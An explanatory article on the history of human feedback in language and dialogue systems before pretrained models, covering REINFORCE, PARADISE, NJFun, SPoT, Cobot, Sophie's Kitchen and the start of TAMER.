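# Human feedback for language systems before large pretrained models

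## Language models, rewards and kinds of feedback

Human feedback is any judgement, correction or reaction that people give to a language system's output and that researchers then use to change the system. Since the late 1990s, researchers have used it to train dialogue systems, translators, summarisers and chatbots, most of them small systems that did a single task. The best-known later method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF became famous through the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022.

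### Learning by imitation

Before large pretrained models, a translation system could only translate, and a summariser or chatbot needed its own model and training data. In the 2000s, most translation systems were phrase-based. They cut a sentence into short runs of words, looked up candidate translations for each run in a table compiled from existing human translations, and searched for the combination with the best overall score. In the mid-2010s, recurrent neural networks replaced them. A recurrent network reads a sentence piece by piece, updating an internal state as it goes, and then writes the output one piece at a time. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described a network of this type with eight layers for reading and eight for writing. On a set of isolated simple sentences, human judges found on average 60% fewer translation errors in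 its output than in that of Google's phrase-based system.

These networks are language models in the sense that they assign a probability to every possible output. If x is the input and y the output, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its words, each one conditional on the input and on the words already written:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

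A three-word translation whose words have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The standard way to train a language model is maximum likelihood. Developers collect inputs and human-written outputs, called references, and adjust the model's parameters to make the references as probable as possible. In practice they maximise the sum of the logarithms of the word probabilities, which gives the same result and is easier to compute.

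Maximum likelihood training teaches a model to imitate reference texts, but it doesn't measure how well a different output would serve the reader. Suppose the reference is "The meeting is postponed until Friday". "They have moved the meeting to Friday" would serve a reader just as well, while "The meeting is postponed until Monday" would make the reader miss the meeting. Because the wrong sentence shares all but its last word with the reference, training raises the probability of most of it, and it can easily end up more probable than the good paraphrase. Probability under such a model reflects how closely an output resembles the training text, which is only loosely connected with how much anyone would like it. The training text may itself be poor. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods for text generation, makes this point about models trained on noisy, error-filled text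 from the internet.

Some requests have no correct output to imitate. In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both poems were fluent and on topic, and no fact about the world determines which is better, so someone has to read them and choose.

### Policies, rewards and the REINFORCE rule

Reinforcement learning can train on such choices because it needs no example of the right output, only a number for each output the system produces. This number is the reward, and training aims to raise its average. The policy is the rule that gives each possible output its probability. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) treats the text generator as the policy, a sentence or conversation as its input, and a person's judgement of the output, on a scale from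 0 to 1, as the reward.

The simplest training rule of this type is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) set out in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The policy draws an output y at random according to its own probabilities, receives a reward r, and changes its parameters θ by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability of the output under the policy, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make that output more likely. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The update makes the output more likely when the reward r is above the baseline b, and less likely when r is below it.

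A toy example shows what the baseline does. A station chatbot has three possible replies to the question "When is the next train to Leeds?" Reply A gives the time, and users rate it 0.9. Reply B asks which station the user is at, and users rate it 0.5. Reply C is "I don't know", and users rate it 0.1. The model keeps one adjustable score per reply and computes the probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing each exponential by their total. All three scores start at zero, so each reply has a probability of one third. Under the rule, the score of the drawn reply changes by α(r − b) times one minus its probability, and every other score changes by −α(r − b) times that reply's own probability. In this example, α is 1.

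With no baseline (b = 0), if the model draws C, the score of C rises by 0.1 × 2/3, or 0.067, and the scores of A and B each fall by 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.033. The probability of C, the worst reply, rises from 33.3% to 35.6% because the model drew it and its reward was above zero. If b is instead 0.5, the average reward of the three replies, the same draw gives r − b = −0.4. The score of C then falls by 0.267, and its probability drops to 25.1%. The table gives the probabilities after one step for each possible draw.

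| Reply drawn | Reward | A, B, C without a baseline | A, B, C with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 55.2%, 22.4%, 22.4% | 42.7%, 28.6%, 28.6% |
| B | 0.5 | 27.4%, 45.2%, 27.4% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| C | 0.1 | 32.2%, 32.2%, 35.6% | 37.4%, 37.4%, 25.1% |

Without a baseline, every draw raises the score of the reply drawn. The rule still lowers C's score on average, because draws of A and B lower it by more than draws of C raise it. Drawing A, B or C changes C's score by −0.300, −0.167 or +0.067 respectively, an average of −0.133. With the baseline, the changes are −0.133, 0 and −0.267, and the average is again −0.133. Williams proved more generally that the average step points towards higher expected reward for any baseline that does not depend on the output just drawn. A good baseline reduces the scatter of the individual steps around that average, so learning needs fewer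 draws.

The difference matters more when there are few draws. In the toy model, A and B are soon drawn, which repairs the damage, but a log of real use often holds only one output for each input. If that output was bad and had a reward of 0.1, no other draw will lower its probability. Kreutzer and colleagues describe this as a form of degenerate behaviour in learning from logs, in which training cannot actively discourage a poor output as long as rewards are never negative. One of their two remedies is to subtract the running average of past rewards from each new reward.

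Williams had already suggested using a running average as the baseline, while conceding that there was no mathematical reason to prefer one baseline over another. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, an algorithm that Lambert describes for present-day language models, still uses an average. It draws several replies to the same prompt, and the baseline for each reply is the average reward of the others. If the station chatbot drew all three of its replies, the baseline for C would be 0.7.

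When a whole sentence gets a single rating, REINFORCE does not separate its good words from its bad ones, a problem that the toy model hides. The logarithm of a sentence's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its words, so REINFORCE multiplies the gradient for every word by the same r − b. If a translation with nine good words and one bad one gets a low rating, all ten words become less likely in that context. The system can learn which word was at fault only from many more ratings, of other sentences in which the nine good words occur without the bad one.

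### One judgement among very many possible outputs

Real text generators choose among far more than three replies. Kreutzer and colleagues give the example of a translation system with a vocabulary of 30,000 words or word pieces and room for 100 of them in a sentence, which gives 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, a number with 448 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and only a handful are good translations of any given input.

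A user, by contrast, sees one output and judges only that one. Researchers call this judgement bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler who pulls one lever learns what that machine pays on that pull, but not what the neighbouring machines would have paid. Kreutzer and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect anything richer from people who use a chatbot or a commercial translator. A reference translation is far more informative, because at every position it identifies one word that should gain probability at the expense of the other 29,999 in the vocabulary. A rating of 0.4 for a whole sentence is a single number, and a system can't tell from it whether a better sentence exists or what it would look like.

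Hardly anyone trains a text generator on human feedback from scratch. A policy that started by giving every word equal probability would produce random strings, and the users rating them would almost never see a sentence. Researchers therefore first train the policy by maximum likelihood on whatever reference outputs they have, which concentrates its probability on plausible outputs, and then use feedback to choose among those. If the first stage makes a good output extremely improbable, however, the policy will almost never produce it, so users will have little chance to reward it.

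### Ratings, comparisons, corrections and behaviour

People can express a judgement in several ways, which differ in how much effort they take and how much a system can learn from them.

A rating places one output on a scale, such as good or bad, or one to five stars. Once a person has read the output, rating it takes one click, and the number can be used directly as r in the REINFORCE rule. *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (2021), a survey of interactive methods, describes numerical feedback as convenient but limited in the information it carries. Three stars, for example, may mean a clumsy but accurate translation or an elegant one with a wrong date. *Bridging the Gap* notes that reducing a complex text to one score can be an ill-defined task on which people's ratings vary, and that scores may fail to separate outputs of similar quality.

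In a comparison, a person sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. They don't have to decide what a rating of "four" means, but they have to read two texts, and the system has to produce the second one specially. The choice ranks the outputs without measuring how much better the winner is or whether either is good. To turn these choices into a reward, researchers usually fit hidden scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which converts two scores into the probability that people prefer one item to the other.

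Kreutzer and colleagues question the common belief that comparisons are easier and more reliable than ratings. In their translation experiment, raters agreed with one another more when they gave ratings on a five-point scale than when they chose between pairs. Two translations of one sentence may differ by only a few words, which makes the choice close to arbitrary, and researchers can at least correct ratings for a rater who is always strict or always generous. *Bridging the Gap*, by contrast, says that rankings tend to be easier to collect than scores. The translation experiment covered only one task, and choosing between outputs may well be easier than rating them when they differ widely.

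Corrections take the most effort from the user, who must notice what is wrong, know what would be right and type it in. For a translation, that means knowing both languages. The corrected text gives the learner a new reference, which it can train on by maximum likelihood without reinforcement learning, and the differences between the two versions show where the mistakes were. Translators call a corrected machine translation a post-edit. Written comments such as "leaves out the ethical concerns" take similar effort and give similar information. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the field, reports a finding that labellers took about three times as long to write this kind of feedback as to state a preference.

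The last kind of signal is implicit feedback, a by-product of ordinary use. Systems can collect it in very large amounts without interrupting users or asking them for extra work. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that a system could record whether people copy or share its output unchanged, and treat this as positive feedback. In dialogue, researchers have used the length and sentiment of people's replies. But researchers have to guess what these signals mean. A long reply to a chatbot, for example, may come from someone who is enjoying the conversation or from someone who has to explain the same problem again.

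### The later procedure, and where "before pretraining" ends

RLHF today combines several of these parts, and Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts the reward a person would give a new output. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm related to REINFORCE updates the language model, usually with a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Because the reward model can score any number of outputs for the same input, training no longer has to wait for a person to judge each one.

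Current practice differs from the early work mainly in the language model used in the first of these steps. This model is pretrained, meaning it learns to predict very large amounts of general text before anyone adapts it to a task. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), whose survey *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* includes 22 papers from the earlier period, date the change to about 2018. They count ELMo and BERT, two models that learned general-purpose representations of language from large collections of text, among the first large language models. Some of the 22 papers date from 2019 but still used older kinds of model, so the two periods differ more clearly in method than in date.

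GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a borderline case. ELMo and BERT mainly helped other systems interpret their input, whereas GPT-2 wrote text itself, having learned to do so from millions of web pages. It belongs to the later period by the definition of Kirk and colleagues. But the first experiments that trained it on human preferences, in the same year, still had much in common with the earlier work, because the researchers adapted the model to one narrow task at a time, such as summarising an article, and nobody yet expected it to follow instructions in general.

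## 1997 to 2007: Dialogue systems fitted to their users' ratings

In the late 1990s, callers could find a train or plan a trip by talking to a computer over the telephone. A speech recogniser turned their words into text, often with errors. A dialogue manager then decided what to do next, and a language generator put the decision into words. Developers wrote the rules for the dialogue manager and the generator by hand, and they disagreed about many of them. For example, repeating every town name back to the caller made the call longer, but skipping that check risked looking up the wrong train. Researchers at AT&T Labs began to use callers' opinions and the records of their calls to settle such questions.

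### PARADISE: predicting satisfaction from the record of a call

An earlier study compared two Italian train-timetable systems. System A asked callers to confirm each detail explicitly, while system B confirmed details in passing. Callers got the right information from A more often, but their calls took about twice as long. The researchers had no way to tell whether accuracy or call length mattered more. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed working this out from callers' satisfaction.

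PARADISE is a procedure for evaluating dialogue systems. Callers carry out set tasks, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, and then fill in a survey, which gives each call a satisfaction score. From the record of the same call, researchers measure how well the task went and what it cost the caller, for instance in time or in number of utterances. A regression, a standard statistical method for predicting one quantity from several others, then finds the weights α, w₁, w₂ and so on that make this formula the best predictor of satisfaction:

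Performance = α N(κ) − w₁ N(c₁) − w₂ N(c₂) − …

Here κ (kappa) is task success and each c is a cost. To compute κ, researchers take the proportion of details, such as the departure city, that the system and the caller exchanged correctly, P(A), and correct it for the proportion they would have got right by chance, P(E):

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

If 79.5% of the details are right and chance alone would give 7.9%, κ is 0.777. The function N converts each measurement into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average for that measure. This puts seconds, utterances and proportions on one scale, so the sizes of the weights can be compared.

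Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with sixteen invented calls, half of them to system A and half to system B. The regression keeps two measurements, task success and the number of utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings. It drops the total number of utterances, which rises and falls almost in step with the number of repairs. The result is

Performance = 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs).

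In these data κ averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and repairs average 18.5 with a standard deviation of 12.3. A caller who got every detail right (κ = 1) after 10 repair utterances is 0.73 standard deviations above average on success and 0.69 below average on repairs. The call therefore scores 0.40 × 0.73 + 0.78 × 0.69 = 0.83. Satisfaction averages 2.75 with a standard deviation of 1.84, so the formula predicts a satisfaction of 2.75 + 0.83 × 1.84, or 4.3. The caller's actual score was 4. The table shows the same calculation for four of the sixteen calls.

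| System | κ | Repair utterances | Performance | Predicted satisfaction | Actual satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.47 | 5.5 | 6 |
| A | 1 | 10 | 0.83 | 4.3 | 4 |
| A | 1 | 30 | −0.44 | 1.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.19 | 18 | −0.61 | 1.6 | 1 |

The third caller, who got everything right, was about as unhappy as the fourth, who got almost nothing right. On average, the formula gives system A a score of −0.44 and system B, which is quicker but less accurate, a score of 0.44. With so few calls, the difference is not statistically significant. The formula accounts for 92% of the variance in satisfaction, but the calls are invented, so neither that figure nor the weights are evidence about real callers.

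PARADISE is an early form of reward model because, once the regression has produced the weights, researchers can stop collecting surveys and predict satisfaction for any new call from its record. Later reward models take the text itself as input, whereas PARADISE depends on a few measurements that researchers choose in advance. If those measurements miss something that callers care about, no choice of weights can correct for it. In an example from Walker and colleagues, a system that suggests a slow local train when an express is available gets the same κ as one that suggests the express.

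A survey at the end of a call also yields only one opinion of the whole call. REINFORCE has a similar problem when it has to spread a single rating over all the words of a sentence. PARADISE partly solves this by letting researchers apply the fitted formula to one part of a call, such as the exchange that corrects a wrong departure city. In the invented example, system A's way of correcting the city scores −0.28 and system B's scores 0.45. This assumes that whatever predicts satisfaction with whole calls also predicts satisfaction with their parts, which Walker and colleagues acknowledge would need to be tested.

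They also warn against applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks before researchers have repeated the fitting on many of them. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) says that PARADISE is still a common baseline for evaluating dialogue systems, but that researchers now use it much less for sophisticated chatbots, which are too complex for it. For example, an open-ended chat has no fixed list of details from which to compute κ.

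### NJFun: learning when to ask and when to confirm

PARADISE can rank two systems only after someone has built both. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Singh, Litman and colleagues had a computer search for a good policy instead. Their system, NJFun, told callers about things to do in New Jersey. It needed a type of activity, a place and a time of day to query its database.

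The designers fixed most of NJFun's behaviour by hand and left two kinds of decision open. The first was how freely to let the caller speak. NJFun could open with "How may I help you?", which invites a full request but makes speech recognition harder, or it could tell the caller to name an activity. The second was whether to confirm a detail the recogniser had just picked up or go straight on to the next.

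To make these decisions, NJFun reduced the conversation so far to a state with seven features: whether it had greeted the caller, which detail it was working on, whether it had a value for that detail, how confident the recogniser was or whether the caller had confirmed the value, how often NJFun had asked for the detail, how wide a range of answers the recogniser had been listening for, and whether earlier details had caused trouble. Only 62 combinations of these features could occur in a call. NJFun had a choice between two actions in 42 of them, so there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

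Singh and colleagues could not test trillions of policies on callers one at a time, so they built a training version of NJFun that chose at random whenever it had a choice. They first made sure that every possible sequence of prompts would make sense to a caller. Fifty-four AT&T employees with no connection to the project phoned the system from their offices to carry out six set tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. The calls produced 311 complete dialogues, each of which received a reward of +1 if NJFun queried the database with exactly the right three details, and −1 otherwise.

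From these calls they estimated a Markov decision process, a table of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each next state. The estimates are simple proportions. If NJFun confirmed a detail 50 times in some state and the caller said "yes" 40 times, the estimated probability of moving to the "confirmed" state is 0.8. The value Q of taking action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

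where R is the immediate reward, which is zero until the call ends, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and "max" means that the system takes the best action a′ available there. Suppose that calls go on to earn 0.5 on average after a "yes" and −0.2 after a "no". Confirming is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.36. If calls that skip the confirmation go on to earn 0.1, the policy should confirm. The computer repeats this calculation over all the states until the values stop changing, and then picks the action with the higher value in each.

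This procedure makes good use of scarce data, because every call that passes through a state helps to evaluate the actions there, whatever the system did before or afterwards. For example, the system used the two opening prompts 155 and 156 times. The resulting policy began with the open-ended question and used more restrictive prompts if it had to ask again. It mostly confirmed details when the recogniser's confidence was low, but the threshold varied with the detail and with how the call had gone.

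Singh and colleagues then held this policy constant and had 21 other employees carry out the same tasks, in 124 dialogues. Task completion rose from 52% to 64%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). A more lenient measure, which gave partial credit when NJFun left a detail open, improved significantly.

None of the callers' average ratings changed significantly. After each call, they rated it good, so-so or bad, and scored from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with four statements about the system.

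| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 52% | 64% |
| Overall feedback (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| It was easy to find the place | 3.38 | 3.39 |
| I knew what I could say | 3.71 | 3.64 |
| NJFun understood me | 3.42 | 3.52 |
| I would use it regularly | 2.87 | 2.72 |

Fewer callers gave very good or very bad ratings to the learned policy than to the random one, and Singh and colleagues had no firm explanation. The reward may have measured something callers cared about less than the researchers expected. For example, if NJFun missed the time of day and read out every winery near Lambertville, the call earned −1, even though the caller may have heard a suitable winery in the list. With only 21 test callers, the researchers could also have missed a modest change in opinion. Either way, training on task completion was no substitute for training on satisfaction,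 and Singh and colleagues suggested learning a reward function in future work.

The policy may also have suited experienced callers better than new ones. On the last four tasks, completion rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two, when callers were new to the system, it fell from 66% to 55%, though not significantly. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy had become slightly tuned to experienced users because it had learned from people who each called up to six times. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the effect of experience is hard to separate from differences between the tasks.

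A random policy is also a weak baseline. Singh and colleagues therefore looked for training calls in which the random choices happened to match one of five simple policies that designers might have picked by hand. In the 11 calls where NJFun always let the caller speak freely and always confirmed, the average reward was 0.27. The other four simple policies averaged below zero, and the 12 calls that matched the learned policy averaged 0.67. That last figure is biased upward because the same calls had helped to select the policy. With new callers, the learned policy averaged 0.274, almost the same as the best simple policy. A designer who guessed well might therefore have achieved most of the gain, though 11 calls are too few to be sure.

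The state space was small enough for 311 calls to suffice, but it left out facts that might have helped, such as how well the recogniser had done over the whole call. Each extra yes-or-no feature can double the number of states and so halve the number of calls through each. Singh and colleagues had no general method for choosing the features and left this to a skilled designer. To check their own choice, they drew 1,000 policies at random and compared the reward that the estimated process predicted for each with the average reward in the matching training calls. The correlation was 0.31, rising to 0.5 among policies with more than 10 matching calls, so the seven features captured some of callers' behaviour but left much unexplained.

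### SPoT: rating sentences and picking the best

After the dialogue manager has chosen what to communicate, the system still has to word it. Suppose a caller to a travel system has asked to fly from Newark to Dallas on 1 September. The system needs to confirm the two cities and the date, and ask for a departure time. It can do this in one question or five short sentences, and in many orders. Most research systems of the time filled in templates, so developers had to foresee every combination of things the system might need to express.

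*SPoT* (Walker, Rambow and Rogati, 2001) divided the task between a simple generator and a separate ranker. The generator combined the pieces of each turn at random, by merging clauses, joining them with "and" or putting a full stop between them, and produced up to 20 versions. The ranker then chose one. It was trained on ratings from two expert judges, who scored all 1,868 versions of 100 turns from 25 dialogues on a scale of 1 to 5. A single question that included the date and both cities scored 5, while a version that began "Leaving in September. Leaving on the 1st." scored 2.

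The ranker gives each version x a score F(x), the sum of many small bonuses and penalties. A plan with two or more pronouns loses 0.85, for example, and a third pronoun costs it another 0.34. An algorithm called RankBoost sets these amounts, choosing from 3,291 automatically generated features. It doesn't try to reproduce the ratings themselves. It turns them into pairs of versions of the same turn, of which the judges rated x above y, and minimises the sum over all pairs of

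exp(−(F(x) − F(y))).

A pair adds 0.37 to the sum if the ranker scores the preferred version one point higher than the other, and 2.72 if one point lower. As in the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between the two scores matters. Twenty versions of a turn yield up to 190 pairs. Using only the order of the ratings discards the size of the gaps between them, but it also keeps a turn that is hard to word well from lowering the scores of all its versions.

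On turns outside its training data, the ranker's choices had an average rating of 4.56, compared with 4.82 for the best available versions and 2.76 for random choices. The ranker had thus learned the preferences of two judges, which other people might not share. Rambow, Rogati and Walker, in *Evaluating a Trainable Sentence Planner for a Spoken Dialogue System* (2001), therefore asked 60 colleagues from outside the project to read five dialogues and rate different wordings of 20 turns. SPoT and the travel system's own templates both averaged 3.9. Two planners with hand-written rules averaged 3.4 and 3.5, a version with one sentence per piece of information averaged 3.0, and random combinations averaged 2.7.

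Developers had refined the templates over about 18 months, whereas collecting the ratings for SPoT took three person-days. The three days exclude the time spent building SPoT's generator and its dictionary of sentence structures, and Rambow and colleagues concede that templates could reach any standard with enough work. Still, the experiment shows that a few days of judgements could replace much hand-tuning, and that the preferences of two judges carried over to a larger group, at least on average.

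### Rankers for individual people

An average rating can hide large disagreements between raters. In *Individual and Domain Adaptation in Sentence Planning for Dialogue* (2007), Walker, Stent and colleagues applied the same method to a system that recommended and compared restaurants in New York. Two of the researchers, A and B, separately rated 1,830 descriptions from 1 to 5. One recommendation for a Thai restaurant put the verdict first and all the reasons in the same long sentence. A rated it 1 and B rated it 4. Another used short sentences and put the verdict last. A rated it 4 and B rated it 2.

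The researchers trained one ranker on A's ratings, one on B's and one on the average of the two. They then measured how often each ranker put a pair of recommendations in the wrong order, which random ranking would do half the time.

| Ranker trained on | Pairs misordered, by A's ratings | Pairs misordered, by B's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A's ratings | 17% | 52% |
| B's ratings | 52% | 17% |
| The average | 29% | 27% |

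For recommendations, a ranker trained on one person's ratings was useless for the other person, and a ranker trained on the average ratings didn't work very well for either. Averaging hid the differences between their preferences. For example, two descriptions of the Thai restaurant both averaged 3.5, but A rated them 4 and 2, while B rated them 3 and 5. The two people's differences mattered less for comparisons between restaurants, where a ranker trained on one person misordered 23% to 30% of the other's pairs.

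Two raters, both co-authors of the study, can't show how common such differences are. But when Walker and colleagues re-examined the ratings of the 60 people who had judged SPoT, they found significant differences between raters, so A and B are probably not unusual. The practical obstacle is the number of ratings each user must give. A and B each rated 600 recommendations. About 120 would be enough to bring the error down to roughly 20%, but the researchers doubted that ordinary users would provide even that many. They suggested showing new users only the examples on which earlier users had disagreed most, asking for ratings during the conversation, or using reading time as an implicit signal.

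### Reranking and changing the generator

SPoT and its restaurant successor trained only their rankers and left their generators unchanged. This made personal rankers easy to build, because all users could share one generator. A ranker also scores finished text, so it can use features of a whole turn, such as the number of pronouns or whether the verdict comes last. A generator that builds the turn piece by piece would need rules to account for these features in advance. A badly trained ranker can do only limited harm, because it can pick only from what the generator already produces.

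For the same reason, reranking can't produce anything new. If one in five of the generator's outputs is good, 20 attempts will include at least one good output 99% of the time, but if only one in a thousand is good, that chance falls to 2% and even a perfect ranker would hardly help. In the restaurant system, the generator already produced good candidates. When people picked the best of ten, their choices averaged between 4.4 and 4.6 for the three types of description, while the choices of the ranker trained on average ratings scored between 3.4 and 3.9. The hand-written templates scored between 3.6 and 4.1 on comparisons and 4.2 on recommendations, so a better ranker could have matched or beaten them with the same generator.

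Reranking also requires generating and ranking candidates every time the system speaks. Walker and colleagues note that computing the features and ranking the outputs took long enough to be a concern in live conversation. NJFun avoided this delay because it changed the policy itself, and after training it only had to look up the best action for its current state. Its reward also came at the end of the call, so it could learn that a question that slows the conversation can prevent a failure later. SPoT's judges rated one turn at a time, and their ratings contained no information about how a caller would respond.

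## 2000 to 2018: Agents trained live by a person's approval

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a machine with a mind like a child's and then educating it. The teaching would include rewards and punishments to make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it had just done.

Half a century later, several groups let ordinary computer users train agents this way. An agent is a program that takes one action after another in some environment, and a person watching it could signal "good" or "bad" at any moment. NJFun's reward had come only at the end of a call, so the computer had to work out which of its decisions had helped. A trainer who reacts within seconds largely removes that problem, and needs only an opinion of what the agent is doing. But people did not use the two signals the way reinforcement learning algorithms assume.

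### Cobot: five months of rewards in a chat room

LambdaMOO was a text-based online world whose users moved between rooms, chatted, and acted by typing verbs such as "hug". Cobot, a program that answered questions about who talked to whom, was active there from September 1999. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes how Cobot's developers changed it in May 2000 so that every few minutes it chose one of nine actions without being asked. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, comment on the mood of the room, raise a topic in one of four ways, or start a "roll call" in one of two. A roll call was a LambdaMOO game in which someone announced a sentiment, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who agreed joined in.

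Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted a hug as weak praise and a spank as weak punishment, because people already used these verbs on one another. It applied each signal to its most recent unprompted action, which was sometimes the wrong one, such as when a user was rewarding Cobot for answering a question.

Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. Isbell and colleagues chose this design because they expected users' tastes to differ and a few enthusiasts to give most of the feedback, and they didn't want those few to decide how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

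Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person, "User M", supplied 594 of the signals, almost a fifth of the total. For most users, the learned policy stayed close to a random choice among the nine actions, but Cobot did learn the preferences of some of the most active users. User M liked roll calls, and the policy for User M came to choose them 99% of the time. "User S", who gave 69 signals, preferred remarks about the mood of the room, and the policy for User S chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. When User M came in, Cobot started more roll calls, and when User M left, it went back to a more even mixture.

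Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which is normally a sign of failed learning, but Isbell and colleagues give two other reasons. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, so an action that once amused them could later irritate them. Satisfied users also gave less feedback, as User M and User S did when Cobot's behaviour came to match their wishes. It is therefore unclear from the average reward alone whether users were bored or contented. The match between User M's rewards and Cobot's roll calls is better evidence that the training worked, though it doesn't show that anyone came to enjoy Cobot's company more.

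### Sophie's Kitchen: what people mean by a reward

Cobot's users came and went, so nobody could ask them what they had meant by their feedback. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied what people mean by their feedback in a laboratory, using a computer game. The player teaches a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake by mixing flour and eggs, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven. Players can't give orders, but they can drag the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1, and click on an object to show that the reward is about it.

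Sophie learns by Q-learning. This algorithm estimates the same Q values that NJFun's developers used, but it corrects them after every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

Here r is the player's reward, α (0.3 in the game) is the size of the correction, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.75, a reward counts a quarter less for each step it lies in the future. The formula credits r to the action Sophie has just taken.

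All but one of the 18 players taught Sophie to bake the cake, but many also used the rewards to encourage future actions. For eight players, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen players encouraged Sophie to pick up the empty bowl or tray by praising it while it was still on the shelf. The algorithm could not represent this encouragement, so it credited the praise to Sophie's previous action, such as turning to face the shelf.

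On average, 69.8% of the players' rewards were positive, and most players already favored positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that players gave up on punishment because a Q-learning agent updates its estimates without an immediate visible reaction. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that a cute robot makes this bias toward positive rewards worse.

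Unlike Cobot's users, Sophie's players gave more rewards per action as the training went on, and they explained in interviews that they had noticed their feedback working. The settings may account for the difference. Sophie's players wanted to finish a single session, and the researchers paid them according to the result, whereas Cobot's users had months and no goal to reach.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in another paper titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, gave players a separate way to offer advice. Players could send guidance messages by right-clicking an object, which directed Sophie's attention to it. The paper found significant improvements on several measures of learning. The thesis *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) reports that guided agents needed fewer actions and failed less often. Thomaz also had Sophie look at the objects it might use next before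 acting. Players then gave more guidance when Sophie had many options and less when it had few.

Thomaz also argued that "bad" means both that the last action was wrong and that the agent should correct it. In a new version of the game, Sophie responded to a clearly negative reward by reversing its last action if it could, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. Ninety-seven people each played one of the two versions online.

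| Average per player | Ordinary learning | With reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Failed attempts before the first cake | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Actions before the first cake | 209 | 165 |
| Actions in the whole training | 256 | 224 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the last. They show that the reversal rule is useful, but not that the players meant "go back". Undoing a bad step would keep any learner away from disasters, such as putting the eggs in the oven, whatever the trainer meant.

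### TAMER: predicting the trainer's next reaction

Generous feedback causes a more serious problem in an algorithm that adds up future rewards. Suppose a robot is two steps from a charging station, where the training ends. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the station and −0.5 for each step away from it. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight there earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Stepping forward and back for ever earns

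1 − 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × 1 − 0.9³ × 0.5 + … = 0.55 / 0.19 = 2.9.

An agent that maximises the sum will pace back and forth and never arrive. To prevent this, the trainer would have to punish each backward step by more than 0.71, which few people would work out. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues call such loops positive reward cycles in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) and note that they had often occurred in earlier studies.

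Heavier discounting helps. With γ at 0.75, as in Sophie's Kitchen, walking to the station earns 1.75 and the loop earns 1.43. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) went further and ignored future rewards altogether. They reasoned that a person who says "good" has already considered the consequences. For example, someone training a Tetris agent may praise a placement that clears no lines because it leaves a slot for a later piece. If the praise already accounts for long-term effects, adding up later praise counts those effects twice.

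TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", works in three steps.

1. It assigns each signal to an action. In Tetris the pieces fall slowly enough for the trainer to judge each placement separately. In faster tasks the agent may have acted several times before the trainer reacts, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event, so TAMER divides the signal among the actions in a short stretch of time before it. If three actions fall in that stretch and are equally likely to have prompted the signal, each gets a third.
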